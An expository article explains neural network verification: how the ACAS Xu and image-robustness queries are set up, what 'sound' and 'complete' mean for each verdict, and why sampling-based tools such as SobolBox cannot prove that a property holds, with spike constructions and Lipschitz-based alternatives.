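# What a Failed Search for Counterexamples Shows About a Neural Network: Soundness, Completeness and Coverage in Sampling-Based Verification

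## The question a neural network verifier is asked

Neural network verification means determining whether a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set, which is usually infinite. An engineer may want to know that a collision-avoidance network never reports a clear path when another aircraft is directly ahead, whatever the exact distance and speeds, or that an image classifier keeps its label when every pixel of a picture shifts slightly. Ordinary testing checks the network's outputs on a large collection of inputs. In their survey of verification methods, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out that no such collection can cover an effectively infinite input space, and that a network that performs well on a large sample may still fail on a new input.

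Some verification tools can prove that no bad input exists. Others can only search for one, and a search that finds nothing is easily mistaken for a proof.

### ReLU networks

A feedforward network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For layer i, with the weights in a matrix Wᵢ and the biases in a list bᵢ, the rule is

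zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where z₀ is the input x. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative. Training sets the weights and biases. Verification starts afterwards and treats them as fixed.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a verifier of that name, uses a network small enough to work through by hand. A single input x feeds two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, so the units hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output is the first minus the second. For x = 3, the units hold 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −3, they hold 0 and 3, and the output is −3. The network returns every input unchanged, but these two trials don't prove it. The proof needs two cases, which together cover every number. If x is zero or more, the second unit is zero and the output is x − 0 = x. If x is negative, the first unit is zero and the output is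 0 − (−x) = x.

### The three parts of a query

A verification query consists of a network f, a set of allowed inputs, and a property P that the outputs should have. The allowed set is most often an input box, B: each input variable has its own lower and upper limit and may take any value in between, whatever the other variables do. With two variables the box is a rectangle and with three a brick. With hundreds there is nothing to picture, though the definition stays the same. The question is then:

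**for all x in the box B, does f(x) satisfy P?**

An allowed input on which the output breaks P is a counterexample, and one is enough to make the answer no.

People choose B and P, and the verifier's answer applies only to that choice. A network that passes may still fail on inputs just outside B, or inside B in a way that P does not cover.

### ACAS Xu

The field's best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that recommends horizontal turns to unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the recommendations in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concern about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks. Katz and colleagues studied a set of 45 prototype networks from this work, which together need less than 3 MB.

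Seven variables describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), select one of 45 networks. The other five are the network's inputs. Each network has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLU units in total, and five outputs, which are scores for the five possible advisories: clear of conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

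Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 deals with an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and its box is small:

| Input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 ft | 1,800 ft |
| Angle at which the intruder lies | −0.06 rad | 0.06 rad |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | 3.10 rad | 3.14 rad |
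| Aircraft's own speed | 980 ft/s | 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 960 ft/s | 1,200 ft/s |

(Where the property gives only a lower limit, the upper limit is the top of the variable's full range.) P is the requirement that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. In a counterexample, the network would recommend no turn when the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, which leaves them less than a second.

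This box takes up about one forty-millionth of the volume of the full input range, but it still contains infinitely many encounters. Property 7's box is the full range, with distances from 0 to 60,760 feet and every angle and speed the network accepts. The property requires that one particular network never recommend a strong turn when vertical separation is large. An allowed set can also consist of more than one box. Property 6 allows intruders to the left and right but not ahead, so the angle has two separate intervals, and a tool can treat the query as two boxes.

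ACAS Xu has since become a standard benchmark at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the competing tools on the same queries, with standard file formats and hardware of equal cost, to compare how many queries each tool can settle and how fast. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 186 ACAS Xu instances, each a query with a time limit. Properties 1 to 4 each apply to all 45 networks, which gives 180 instances, and properties 5 to 10 each apply to one network, which gives the other six.

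### Local robustness

The second example is image classification. A classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs one score per label, and here it chooses the label with the highest score. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture, even when it labelled the original correctly. This problem made people want to verify such networks, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

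A network is locally robust around a given picture if no such change exists near it. Take a picture x₀ that the network labels correctly and a small number ε (epsilon). The box contains every picture in which each pixel value differs from its value in x₀ by at most ε, and P requires the correct label to score higher than every other label. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 grey pixels, the box has 784 input variables. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Some CIFAR-10 queries in the 2026 competition use an ε of 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255. Pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so these are shifts of one, two and eight steps. Such a box is very narrow in every dimension, but it has thousands of dimensions, compared with five for ACAS Xu.

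The answer can depend on ε. Katz and colleagues also tested one of the ACAS Xu networks for local robustness around five arbitrarily chosen inputs. For the first input, Reluplex found a counterexample at ε = 0.05 and proved that there was none at ε = 0.025. A claim that a network is robust must therefore specify ε. It must also specify x₀, because a proof about one picture of a seven does not apply to any other picture. Benchmarks of this kind therefore contain many queries about the same network, typically one for each picture.

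### Three verdicts

A tool can return one of three verdicts on a query: the property **holds**, it is **violated**, or the answer is **unknown**. Liu and colleagues use the same terms. A "violated" verdict normally comes with a counterexample. "Unknown" means the tool did not reach an answer, and running out of time has the same effect.

Reluplex produced all three outcomes on ACAS Xu. It proved that property 3 holds on all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it. Property 8 requires the network to output "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Reluplex found an input for which the network outputs neither, which confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which covers an enormous box.

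A violation can mean that the property is too strict rather than that the network is at fault. Reluplex found counterexamples to property 2 on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour turned out to be acceptable.

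Competition files use "sat", for satisfiable, to mean that the property is violated, and "unsat" to mean that it holds. A file in VNN-LIB, the standard format for queries, lists conditions on the inputs and outputs, and the tool has to determine whether any input meets all of them at once. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which formally defines the format, calls a query satisfiable if such an input exists and unsatisfiable if none does. To verify a property, the writer of the file states the limits of the box and the opposite of the property, so an input that meets every condition is a counterexample. For property 3, the file gives five pairs of limits, followed by the conditions that the "clear of conflict" score is no higher than each of the other four. For local robustness, the opposite of the property is that some other label does at least as well as the correct one,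 so the file joins the conditions for the other labels with "or".

### Three kinds of tool

Random samplers draw inputs from the box, run the network on each and check the outputs. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) draws 20 points per input variable, spread evenly over the box, and then uses a standard optimiser to push the most extreme outputs further.

Gradient-based attacks calculate how the output responds to small changes in the input and use this to guide the search. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that most worsens the output and puts it back inside the box whenever it leaves. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes DNNF, an entrant that ran PGD in the competition. DNNF is a falsifier, which means it looks for counterexamples and never returns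 "holds".

Formal verifiers such as Reluplex reason about the whole box at once, so a "holds" verdict rests on an argument that covers every allowed input, as the two cases did for the toy network above. Many tools combine approaches. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in 2026, runs PGD first and tries to prove the property if PGD finds nothing.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, whichever kind of tool found it, but a failed search leaves nothing comparable to check. BoxRL-NNV nevertheless returns "holds" when the output range it estimates from its samples excludes any violation. Das ran it on 50 ACAS Xu queries and obtained 20 "holds", 15 "violated" and 15 "unknown". Three of the 20 are for property 2, on the first network of the first, fourth and fifth groups (the groups correspond to the five previous advisories). But the 36 networks on which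 Reluplex tested property 2 are exactly those of the second to fifth groups, and it found counterexamples on all except one. At least one of the "holds" verdicts in the fourth and fifth groups must therefore be wrong, because 100 sample points and an optimiser missed a counterexample.

A hundred points is a small sample, and a larger or better-designed search will miss less. For each of several pictures, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the picture. The runs around each picture all ended at about equally bad outputs, which suggests that there was little worse to find, but the researchers grant that an isolated and much worse point could still exist. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues still consider insufficient to prove that the networks have no faulty behaviour.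 If a search tries millions of inputs from the box and finds no counterexample, what do we know about the rest of the box?

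## What "sound" and "complete" promise for each verdict

A tool that has tried millions of inputs without finding a counterexample can return "unknown" or "holds". Whether a user should believe that verdict depends on the tool's soundness and completeness.

A tool is **sound** if it never returns "holds" on a query that has a counterexample. It is **complete** if, given enough time, it returns the correct verdict, "holds" or "violated", on every query. Both definitions cover all possible queries, so one correct answer doesn't show that a tool is sound or complete. An unsound tool may well be right on most queries, but the user can't tell which ones.

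Soundness restricts only the "holds" verdict, so a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound but useless. A complete tool must eventually settle every query correctly, so it is also sound.

Liu and colleagues define completeness differently in their survey, where a complete solver never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. They treat termination, the requirement that the solver finish after finitely many steps, as a separate condition. Taken literally, their definition counts a program as complete even if it prints "holds" for every query without running the network. They promise correct results only from a solver that is sound, complete and terminating, which rules out such a program. Their condition on "violated" addresses methods that compute a wider range of outputs than the network can produce. If the extra outputs include a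 forbidden one, such a method may return "violated" although the property holds. Liu and colleagues would call a solver that gives this false alarm incomplete, not unsound.

Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) survey 39 methods in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* and point out that verification is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every query. Designers therefore usually give up soundness, completeness or a reasonable running time, and recent tools commonly give up completeness.

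### Other uses of the same words

Some papers define "sound" and "complete" in ways that conflict with the definitions used here. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call an algorithm sound only if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples genuine, so a false "violated" also makes a tool unsound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm complete if it recognises every true property as true, and its definition doesn't cover violated properties.

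Papers can use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. *FAME* (2026), which uses verifiers to explain a network's decisions, describes soundness as "no false positives". Meng and colleagues write in their survey that a sound verifier prevents false negatives and may tolerate false positives. Under both descriptions, a sound verifier never passes a network that has a counterexample. The labels differ because a positive in *FAME* is a certificate that the property holds, while a positive in the survey's definition of soundness is an alarm, as in a medical test.

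The survey's definition of completeness does differ, though. Under it, a complete verifier raises no false alarms but may miss a violation and report the network as safe. By that standard, a random sampler that prints "holds" after every failed search is complete.

In software testing, "sound" can mean either that a tool catches every bug or that every bug it reports is real. Smaragdakis (2016) notes that it has the first meaning for static analysis, which reasons about code without running it, and typically the second for dynamic analysis, which runs the program. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, defines soundness as the ability to detect every error of a certain class. A POSTECH lecture (2026), by contrast, calls a bug finder sound if every bug it reports is real. Reid's notes on *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)* summarise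 Patrice Godefroid's 2005 argument that researchers should concentrate on "sound bugs", which can actually occur, and that testing remains important because it finds them.

Slides by Smaragdakis reduce all this to one rule, that an analysis is sound if whatever it reports is true. The disagreement is then about what a tool's output means. A bug finder's output means that a particular input causes a failure, while a verifier's "holds" means that no allowed input does. Ma's guide to neural network verification, *Soundness and Completeness*, describes adversarial attacks as sound for falsification but unable to prove robustness. From here on, "sound" refers only to the "holds" verdict.

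### The same search can be sound or unsound

Suppose a program runs a network on a million random inputs and finds no counterexample. If it then prints "unknown", it is sound, because that verdict implies nothing about the inputs it did not try. If it prints "holds" after the same tests, it is unsound.

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that an attack can show that a property is violated but is not complete, so a failed attack does not imply that the property holds.

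The competition's scoring can nevertheless reward a sampler for printing "holds". Under the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong verdict loses 150. Guessing "holds" therefore gains points on average if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers reject a "holds" verdict only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample.

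### Ranges that are too narrow and ranges that are too wide

The toy network in the previous section subtracted one hidden unit from the other and so returned its input. If it adds them instead, the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. For an input box from −2 to 3, the true output range is 0 to 3.

Suppose a sampler splits the box into thirds and draws one input from each: −1.9, 0.5 and 1.5. The outputs are 1.9, 0.5 and 1.5. To raise the highest output, a local optimiser starts from −1.9 and moves to the edge of the box at −2, where the output is 2. It stops there because any step back lowers the output. To reduce the lowest output, it starts from 0.5 and ends at 0, where the output is also 0. The search has found outputs from 0 to 2. This is an **inner approximation** of the output range. The network produces both extremes, but it may also produce outputs beyond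 them, as it does here.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method formal verifiers use, bounds the network's values one operation at a time. For x between −2 and 3, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 3 and ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 2, so their sum lies between 0 and 5. This range is an **outer approximation**, meaning that it contains every possible output but may also contain values that no input produces. Here, no input produces 5, because the two units are never positive together.

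Three properties show what each range is good for:

| Property | Truth | Verdict from the sampled range, 0 to 2 | Verdict from the proven range, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output below 2.5 | Violated, for example at x = 2.8 | "Holds", wrongly | "Unknown" |
| Output below 4 | Holds | "Holds", correct but unproven | "Unknown" |
| Output below 6 | Holds | "Holds", correct but unproven | "Holds", with proof |

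The sampled range gives the same verdict in every row, and nothing in the search shows which of the three is wrong. The proven range settles only the easiest property, but its one "holds" verdict can be trusted. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) explains that any outer approximation encloses everything the network can do, so a property that is true of the whole approximation is true of the network. If the property fails somewhere in the approximation, the result is inconclusive, and the verifier needs a more precise approximation.

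Splitting the box can give more precision. Interval arithmetic gives outputs from 0 to 2 for x from −2 to 0, and outputs from 0 to 3 for x from 0 to 3. Together, these bounds prove that the output stays below 4. Boetius and colleagues classify interval arithmetic alone as incomplete, and describe how splitting the box repeatedly can make a verifier complete.

### What each verdict guarantees

The table below applies the definitions to four kinds of tool, assuming that each tool returns "violated" only when it has a counterexample or a proof that one exists.

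| Tool | "Holds" | "Violated" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampler | No guarantee for untried inputs; a sound sampler never returns this | A counterexample exists, and anyone can rerun it | None of the sampled inputs was a counterexample |
| PGD attack | No guarantee for untried inputs; a sound attack never returns this | A counterexample exists, and anyone can rerun it | None of the inputs it checked was a counterexample |
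| Incomplete verifier | Every allowed input satisfies the property | A counterexample exists | The proven bounds were too wide to settle the query; the property may hold or not |
| Complete verifier | Every allowed input satisfies the property | A counterexample exists, and the tool normally supplies it | Time or memory ran out; the property may hold or not |

An incomplete verifier that uses only bounds can rarely return "violated". Boetius and colleagues explain that bounds disprove a property only if every output within them violates it, which means that every input in the box is a counterexample. SuperSimple therefore uses PGD to reach "violated" verdicts and bounds to reach "holds" verdicts.

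The guarantee behind "violated" is much the same for every tool, because it rests on the counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the competition's organisers checked that each submitted input lay exactly within the stated limits, then ran the network on it in a fixed software setup. If the output also met the conditions exactly, the counterexample was valid. If the output missed them by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise tools that had returned "holds". The check also catches faulty tools such as Agate, another 2026 entrant, whose poor result was partly due to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

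A verifier's "holds" verdict can't be checked so simply. The guarantee in the table applies to the algorithm, and a program that implements the algorithm may not meet it. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* warns that a solver that rounds its numbers may wrongly report that a set of conditions has no solution, and in verification that error can produce a false "holds".

### BoxRL-NNV and SobolBox

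BoxRL-NNV is a hard case for these definitions. It is a sampler, but it also computes output ranges and passes them to a theorem prover, so it looks a good deal like a formal verifier. It works in six steps:

1. Read the lower and upper limit of each input variable.
2. Draw 20 points per input variable (100 for ACAS Xu), spread evenly by Latin hypercube sampling.
3. Run the network on each point and find the lowest and highest value of every output.
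4. Push the values further by starting L-BFGS-B from those extreme points. This local optimiser follows the slope of a function while keeping each variable within its limits.
5. Treat the lowest and highest values found as the limits of each output.
6. Ask the theorem prover Z3 whether any outputs within those limits would break the property. If none would, return "holds".

For property 3 of ACAS Xu, Z3 receives a range for each of the five advisories' scores. It then checks whether "clear of conflict" could have the lowest score while all five stay within their ranges.

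The fifth step is faulty. The earlier steps produce real outputs of the network, and Z3's later reasoning is valid, but a proof needs an outer approximation of the output ranges, and sampling gives an inner one. Z3 therefore proves a property only for the ranges it receives, and the network's outputs can fall outside them. A larger sample or a better optimiser would bring these ranges closer to the true ones but would never show that they match.

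Five separate ranges also allow combinations of scores that the network never produces, so Z3 may find a violation where none exists. This is one reason such a tool can return "unknown". The extra combinations do not make "holds" unsound. If the five ranges were the true ones, they would contain every combination the network produces, and a "holds" verdict would be correct.

Das's successor tool, SobolBox, took part in VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026. It draws its points from a Sobol sequence, which also spreads them evenly. The 2026 version searches much harder. If none of the sampled points is a counterexample, it runs particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate points through the box, guided by the best points found so far, and refines the results with L-BFGS-B. It tests the optima for violations and then searches around them with Sign-OPT, an attack that uses only the network's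 final decisions. SobolBox still passes the extremes it has found to Z3 as if they were limits.

Das's description of the 2026 version of SobolBox, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, states that the computed bounds are under-approximations, another term for inner approximations, and calls the tool's "unsat" results "high-confidence but unsound". The 2025 entry uses the same label. Boetius and colleagues use the term "probably sound" for algorithms whose proofs are valid with a probability fixed in advance, but neither entry gives such a probability for SobolBox.

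The premise of the design is that violations, if there are any, most likely lie near the optima. This is always true of the maximum when a property sets an upper limit on a single output, because if any input pushes the output above 2.5, the input with the highest output does too. The difficulty is finding the highest point in the whole box rather than just the highest one nearby, and the search on the toy network failed to do this. The approach is less suited to properties that compare several outputs. In ACAS Xu, a violation depends on the differences between scores, and the inputs that make each individual score extreme may not be the ones where one score drops below another.

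Das works from samples for generality. SobolBox runs the network without looking inside it, so it makes no assumptions about the architecture. A verifier that propagates bounds needs a rule for every kind of operation in the network. Bright, a verifier still under development that entered in 2026, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units. SobolBox also runs on an ordinary processor and needs no licence, whereas ten of the 13 entrants in 2026 used machines with a GPU. The Sobol construction in SobolBox stops at 21,201 dimensions, so the tool returns "unknown" for networks with more inputs.

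These are good reasons to build a falsifier, but they don't justify the "holds" verdict. SobolBox already omits that verdict for queries with binary inputs and outputs. It handles them with a separate random search, which never returns "unsat" because, as Das explains, a random search cannot prove that the property holds everywhere. The same objection applies to the continuous mode. If anything, testing is more promising for binary inputs, because a network with 20 of them has only 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a program could run every one. If SobolBox returned "unknown" wherever it now returns "unsat", it would be a sound falsifier and find exactly the same counterexamples.

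### What unlimited sampling guarantees

Ma writes that a failed attack teaches the user nothing about whether counterexamples exist. For random sampling that is a little too harsh, since a sampler that never stops does have a guarantee. Suppose each input is an independent, uniform draw from the box, and the violating set takes up a share p of the box's volume, with p greater than zero. One draw misses the violating set with probability 1 − p. All of N draws miss it with probability

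(1 − p)ᴺ,

which shrinks towards zero as N grows. An unlimited search therefore finds a counterexample with probability 1, after 1/p draws on average. Random sampling is in this sense complete in the limit, though only for properties that are violated.

The user can't tell when to stop sampling without knowing p, the fraction of the box that violates the property. Finding a counterexample takes a million draws on average if p is a millionth, and a trillion if p is a trillionth. If the property holds, p is zero and the search never ends. So after any finite run of failures, the network may be safe, or it may be unsafe and the search may need more draws to show it.

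A complete verifier can also take longer than anyone will wait, as Reluplex did on property 7, but it eventually stops, even on safe networks. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of PyRAT, an entrant in both years, describe it as complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always returns true or false given enough time.

The guarantee for sampling also requires the violating set to have some volume, which it usually does. A small change in a ReLU network's input changes its output only slightly, so if one input breaks the property by a margin, nearby inputs break it too. A violation with no margin can occupy a single point. For example, the absolute-value network breaks the property "the output is greater than 0" only at x = 0, and a uniform draw from between −2 and 3 has zero probability of landing there. An optimiser that starts at 0.5 and reduces the output would move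 towards that point.

PGD has the same guarantee if every run starts at a new random point and the tool also checks that point, because the starting points are then a random sample. If PGD always starts from the same point and takes the same steps, it can end at the same harmless input on every run.

None of this helps a sampler that stops after a fixed number of draws and prints "holds". Ma also defines probabilistic verification, which allows a small chance of error. If that chance is 0.001, the tool must withhold its certificate with probability at least 0.999 whenever a counterexample exists. A sampler with a fixed number of draws fails even this weaker test. If the violating set fills 1 per cent of the box, 100 independent draws all miss it with probability about 0.37, and for any larger number of draws, a small enough violating set is just as likely to be missed.

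## Why no finite set of samples proves safety

A sampler doesn't have to draw its points at random. It can spread them evenly, as SobolBox does, or follow the slope of the output, as PGD does. But no choice of points justifies a "holds" verdict if the outputs at those points are all the tool has to go on. The argument runs as follows:

1. A sampling tool's only information about the network is its output at N tested inputs.
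2. Take any N inputs and any network that satisfies the property. Some other ReLU network gives the same outputs at all N inputs and violates the property elsewhere in the box.
3. The tool receives the same information about both networks, so it must return the same verdict on both. If it returns "holds" for the safe network, it also returns "holds" for the unsafe one, which makes it unsound.

The existence of the unsafe network needs a proof, and the proof is a recipe for building it.

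### Adding a spike to a safe network

Choose an untested input c inside the box and a small distance r. For a network with d inputs, define

h(x) = ReLU(1 − (|x₁ − c₁| + … + |x_d − c_d|) / r).

At c, every difference is zero, so h is 1. Away from c, h falls steadily until the differences add up to r, and beyond that the ReLU keeps it at zero. If r is small enough that this spike contains no tested input, h is zero at all N tested inputs.

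The absolute-value network in the previous section satisfies the property "output below 4" for x between −2 and 3. The search there tested only points between −2 and −1.9, points between 0 and 0.5, and the point 1.5. If we add 10h(x) to the network's output, with the spike at c = 1 and r = 0.4, the new network returns 11 at x = 1, which breaks the property. But the spike is zero outside 0.6 to 1.4, so the same search produces the same outputs as before.

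The result is still a ReLU network, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). For d inputs, 2d units in one layer compute the absolute values, and one unit in the next layer computes h from their sum. Each later layer needs one more unit to carry h forward, since a ReLU doesn't change nonnegative numbers. In an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers, this adds 15 units to the existing 300. Subtracting a large enough multiple of h from the "clear of conflict" score makes it the lowest score at c, which violates property 3. Outside the spike, the network gives the same advice as before.

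Random samples can easily miss a spike that existed before the sampling began. With d inputs, the spike fills a volume of (2r)ᵈ/d!. Suppose there are five inputs, each running from 0 to 1, and a spike with r = 0.1 lies wholly inside the box they form. The spike is a fifth as wide as the box along each axis, but it fills only 0.2⁵/120 of the volume, or about 2.7 millionths. A search with 100,000 uniform samples misses it about 77 per cent of the time, and one with a million misses it about 7 per cent of the time.

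### Cleverer searches

PGD also uses the slope of the output at each point it visits, but the slopes do not reveal the spike either. Every tested input lies at least a small distance outside the spike, so the two networks agree in a small neighbourhood around that input and have the same slope there. Choosing each new point based on earlier results does not help, because the tool chooses the same next point for both networks as long as their results so far are the same.

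The recipe places the spike after the search has finished, but a counting argument shows that any search method can also miss a spike that was there from the start. Cutting the five-dimensional box into 100 slices along each input gives 10 billion cells, and so 10 billion possible networks, each with a spike in a different cell. A million tests reach at most a million cells, so they expose at most one in 10,000 of these networks. For any method, random or not, there is therefore at least one network whose spike the tests miss with a probability of 99.99 per cent or more.

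*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) uses the same idea to study how many samples are needed for a harder task, reconstructing an unknown ReLU network with only a small error at every input. The sampling algorithm can use the number of layers and units and an upper limit on the weights, and can choose each point based on earlier results. Even so, for a network with 15 inputs, seven layers of at most 45 units and weights no larger than 2, getting within 1/1024 everywhere would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. If only the average squared error has to be small, the number of samples needed grows far more slowly with the number of inputs.

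This holds for ReLU networks but not for all functions. As Berner and colleagues point out, N samples determine a polynomial in one variable of degree less than N, so a tester who knew that the network computed such a polynomial could work out its value everywhere. Samples don't determine a ReLU network in this way, because a few extra units can change its output in one place without changing it elsewhere.

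### Counterexamples with no volume

Even a very thin spike has some volume, but the violating set in VNN-COMP's SAT ReLU benchmark has zero volume. The benchmark is meant to catch bugs in verifiers, which requires queries whose correct verdicts are known in advance, so its designer built them from logical formulas.

A formula combines variables that are each true (1) or false (0), and it is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. Take the formula "x₁ or x₂ is true, and at least one of them is false". The benchmark's method turns it into a network with two inputs, each free to take any value from 0 to 1, and two outputs. The first output is

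y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Each subtracted term is a penalty for failing one half of the formula, so y₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ + x₂ = 1. That condition also admits x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, which is not an assignment of true and false. The second output, y₂, excludes such inputs. It is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over the variables. This expression equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A counterexample must have y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. Only the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) meet both conditions, and these are the two assignments that satisfy the formula.

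The property is therefore violated exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Katz and colleagues had used a similar translation to prove that verification is NP-hard. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that the earlier test for near-binary inputs accepts every value between 0 and 1, and replace it with the one above. To generate a satisfiable formula, they pick an assignment, then add random clauses that do not contradict it. To generate an unsatisfiable one, they start from a contradiction and repeatedly split a clause in two, adding a variable to one copy and its negation to the other.

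Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 set as 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with between 2 and 100 variables. For the satisfiable formulas, every counterexample is a corner of the box. A finite set of corners has no volume, so a uniform sample of any size has essentially no chance of including one. The competition's tolerance of 0.0001 on outputs hardly changes this. With two variables, the inputs for which y₂ is at most 0.0001 fill 1 part in 50 million of the box, and with more variables the share is far smaller.

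PGD is more likely to reach a corner. Lowering y₂ pushes each variable towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer, and the edge of the box stops it at exactly that value. But the search still has to find a corner that satisfies the formula, and with 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ corners.

### A limit on how fast the output can change

Samples can prove a network safe if the tester knows something more about it, such as a limit on how steeply its output can change. A narrow spike has to be steep, so such a limit would rule it out. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs, where distance is the largest difference in any one input variable.

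Suppose every tested input satisfies the property with a margin of at least m, so the output would have to move by more than m to break it. Then no input within distance m/L of a tested input can be a counterexample. If the tester divides the box into cubes that extend m/L from their centres along each axis and tests every centre, the tests prove that the property holds throughout the box.

The absolute-value network has L = 1. The sampler's three original points gave outputs of 1.9, 0.5 and 1.5, and with L = 1 these prove that the output is at most 3 throughout the box. The highest possible value is at the right-hand edge, which is 1.5 away from the last sample, so the output there is at most 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. This proves the property "output below 4", which the samples alone could not prove, but not the false property "output below 2.5".

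The number of cubes to test grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If m/L is 0.05 and each input runs from 0 to 1, the cubes are 0.1 wide, so each input's range is divided into ten. Five inputs then need 10⁵ tests, which a computer can run in moments, but the 784 pixels of an MNIST picture need 10⁷⁸⁴. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves that if the Lipschitz constant is known, a grid search finds a network's lowest output to within a known error, though the number of grid points grows exponentially in the same way. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) derives a similar guarantee for finding misclassified inputs. *ModelGuard* (2021), which describes a tool for checking models against observed data, calls the uniform grid naive because of this exponential growth. Narrow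 boxes are an exception, because when ε in a local robustness query is no larger than m/L, one test of the original picture proves the property, however many pixels it has.

The tester also has to find L. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard. A larger value is still valid but needs a finer grid. For the absolute-value network, adding up the slopes of the two hidden units gives L = 2. With that value, the three samples no longer prove that the output stays below 4, only that it stays below about 4.5. Estimating L from samples does not work, because the steepest slope between sampled points may be less than the steepest slope in the box. This is the same mistake as treating a sampled output range as the true one. A proven upper limit has to come from the weights or the design of the network. Manino and colleagues, for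 example, include networks whose architecture limits the constant.

This also explains why Berner and colleagues arrive at an enormous but finite number of samples. Limiting a network's size and weights limits its Lipschitz constant, and the researchers prove that a finite number of samples is then enough.

### Padding the sampled range

Random samples can replace the grid if the tester accepts a small chance of error. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) estimate a system's possible outputs by running it on random inputs and taking the convex hull of the resulting outputs. For a single output, this is the range from the lowest to the highest value found. They prove that the estimate converges to the convex hull of all possible outputs as the number of samples grows, but with any finite number it may be too small, as may SobolBox's ranges.

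A follow-up method widens the hull by a fixed amount ε on every side. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, prove that the widened hull contains every possible output with a probability that the user can calculate in advance. The proof covers the edge of the input set with small balls of radius ε/(2L). If at least one sample lands in every ball, each point on the edge is within ε/L of a sample. Its output is then within ε of a sampled output, and the padding covers it. The chance that some ball receives no sample is at most

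D × (1 − q)ᴹ,

where D is the number of balls, M is the number of samples and q is a lower limit on the probability that one draw lands in a given ball. In one example, a small network controls a system with two state variables. With L = 1 and padding of 0.02, 1,400 samples from the edge of the input set are enough for a probability of at least 99.99 per cent.

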